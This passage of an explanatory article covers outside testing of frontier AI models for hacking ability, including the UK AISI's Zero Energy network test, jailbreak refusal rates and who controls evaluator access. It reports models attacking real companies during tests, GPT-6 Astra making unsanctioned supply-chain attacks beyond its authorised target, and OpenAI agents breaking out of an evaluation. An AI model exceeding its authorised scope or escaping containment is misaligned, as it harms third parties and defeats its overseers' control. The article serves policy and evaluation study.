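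Testers must now confirm that a challenge has a solution, so that models don't go looking for one outside the test environment. But a test with a known solution mostly shows whether a model can find what the test's designers already found, and it reveals little about how the model behaves when honest methods fail. To examine that behavior, Anthropic has added a deliberately unsolvable exercise to its pre-release tests. It seems sensible to use solvable tasks to measure capability and simulated impossible ones to measure propensity, though the evaluator then depends on the model behaving in the simulation as it would elsewhere.

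### What Zero Energy revealed

AISI's next major hacking test shows how much an evaluator can learn under the stricter rules. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that internet access stayed off throughout.

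| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the times and costs. The five hours in the title was the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so if the runs were independent, its success rate on this network is above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

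Testing without internet access weakens the evidence from failures far more than the evidence from successes. The two Astra models succeeded without it, and a connection would hardly have made them less able, so the restriction removed little evidence about them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI says that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text or different prompts, and internet access might have helped as well.

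The test also produced a finding that a test with a planted weakness could not have. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. A strict rule that every test must have an intended solution would have excluded Zero Energy. Because the network was sealed, AISI could set a problem without an intended solution and still keep the models away from real targets.

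This evidence was useful to OpenAI because, under its safety framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, meaning that it had not established an upper bound below Critical on the model's capability. Zero Energy provided a direct observation of something close to the behaviour the framework describes, and AISI considers that this supports the Critical rating.

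The result may overstate or understate what the models can do. Nobody was defending the network, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection. A set-up error also gave them more initial access than AISI intended, roughly like that of an attacker who has a foothold but no login details. The next version will test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says in its abstract that they do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, so a member of the public could not count on getting the same help from the released model.

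### What an outsider can learn

A member of the public could not have produced the Zero Energy results either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies a stricter limit to accounts it judges to be high-risk, which could include an independent researcher's. By contrast, Irregular, the firm that built the environments in Anthropic's incidents, could measure real changes in ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on hard challenges of 39 per cent for Astra and 17 per cent for Sol. An outsider who counted only completed answers might have ranked Sol above Astra, because Astra refused more often.

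Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 make the comparison simpler because they are one underlying model with different safeguards.

| Tester | Version | What the tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Fable 5.2, with strong filters | What users get, and how well the safeguards hold | Ability and conduct on tasks that the filters block |
| Approved organisation | Mythos 5.2, with looser filters | Ability at advanced cyber or biology work | Ability at tasks that the model itself still refuses |
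| Trusted tester before release | Filters off, sometimes a helpful-only version | Ability at most dangerous tasks, before the public has access | Whatever the elicitation fails to bring out |

Testing only the public version can miss dangerous conduct as well as dangerous ability. If an outsider had given Fable 5 the exercises that led to Anthropic's incidents, the filters would have blocked the attacks, and the outsider would have had little sign that the same model without its filters would attack real companies. That result would reflect well on Fable 5 as a product, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves inside Anthropic or at an approved organisation.

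Gioino reports a related complaint from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI. Chan says developers use new models internally, sometimes without the usual safeguards, before outsiders have tested them, so the developers' published evaluations may not represent how the models are used.

Outside tests can also contradict a developer's own. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But in AISI's simulations, according to its summary, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain (the outside code that a target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, since the models faced different temptations in the two tests, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that the problem was solved.

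### The developers' reasons

Developers have good reasons to keep the less restricted versions from most people, most obviously the risk of misuse. Anthropic judged the first Mythos model too dangerous for public release because it could find serious software flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor, according to Thesis9. Theft is another concern. Anthropic says Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and every additional organisation with access gives them another place to try to steal it from.

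The incidents added a third reason, which is that even a trusted, well-meaning tester can lose control of a model. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, and AISI's happened at a government institute with its own security team. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, scope and monitoring. Customers who use only the filtered models don't have to.

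These are arguments for careful containment more than for keeping tests in-house, since OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation the company ran internally. Some kinds of access create hardly any new danger. A developer can publish refusal counts, or let outsiders read the records of past tests. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and permission to interview staff about confidential matters, for an initial eight weeks. An investigator with those records can check the company's account of what its models did without running an unfiltered model on another network, but can't use them to answer questions that nobody tested.

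### Who decides

AISI depends on developers' consent, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on them. In September 2026 that consent seemed in doubt. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their latest models until US authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, both already launched. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another reason, "because they're American companies".

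Those reports are out of date. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 12 October 2026) reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. AISI then tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so at least one developer has resumed early access. The arrangement is still fragile, because the US government was able to interrupt Britain's tests with a request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same government was already dictating which companies could use new models.

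The US government's own testing, done by a body called CAISI, began on a similar basis. Cybersecurity Dive describes CAISI's evaluations as voluntary and its testing standards as unclear, and says mandatory reviews are under consideration. A tester that relies on voluntary cooperation has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts persist about the field's independence.

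The European code of practice requires more. Signatories commit to giving evaluation teams the least restricted version of a model where appropriate, and to using qualified independent evaluators. They need not use independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations have the expertise, secure isolation and live monitoring that a tester now needs.

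In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would provide for both outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The inside evaluators could examine the versions that staff use before release, addressing the gap Chan describes, without any unfiltered model having to leave the company's servers. But they would depend on the company for computing, time and information unless the law guaranteed these, along with the right to publish their findings.
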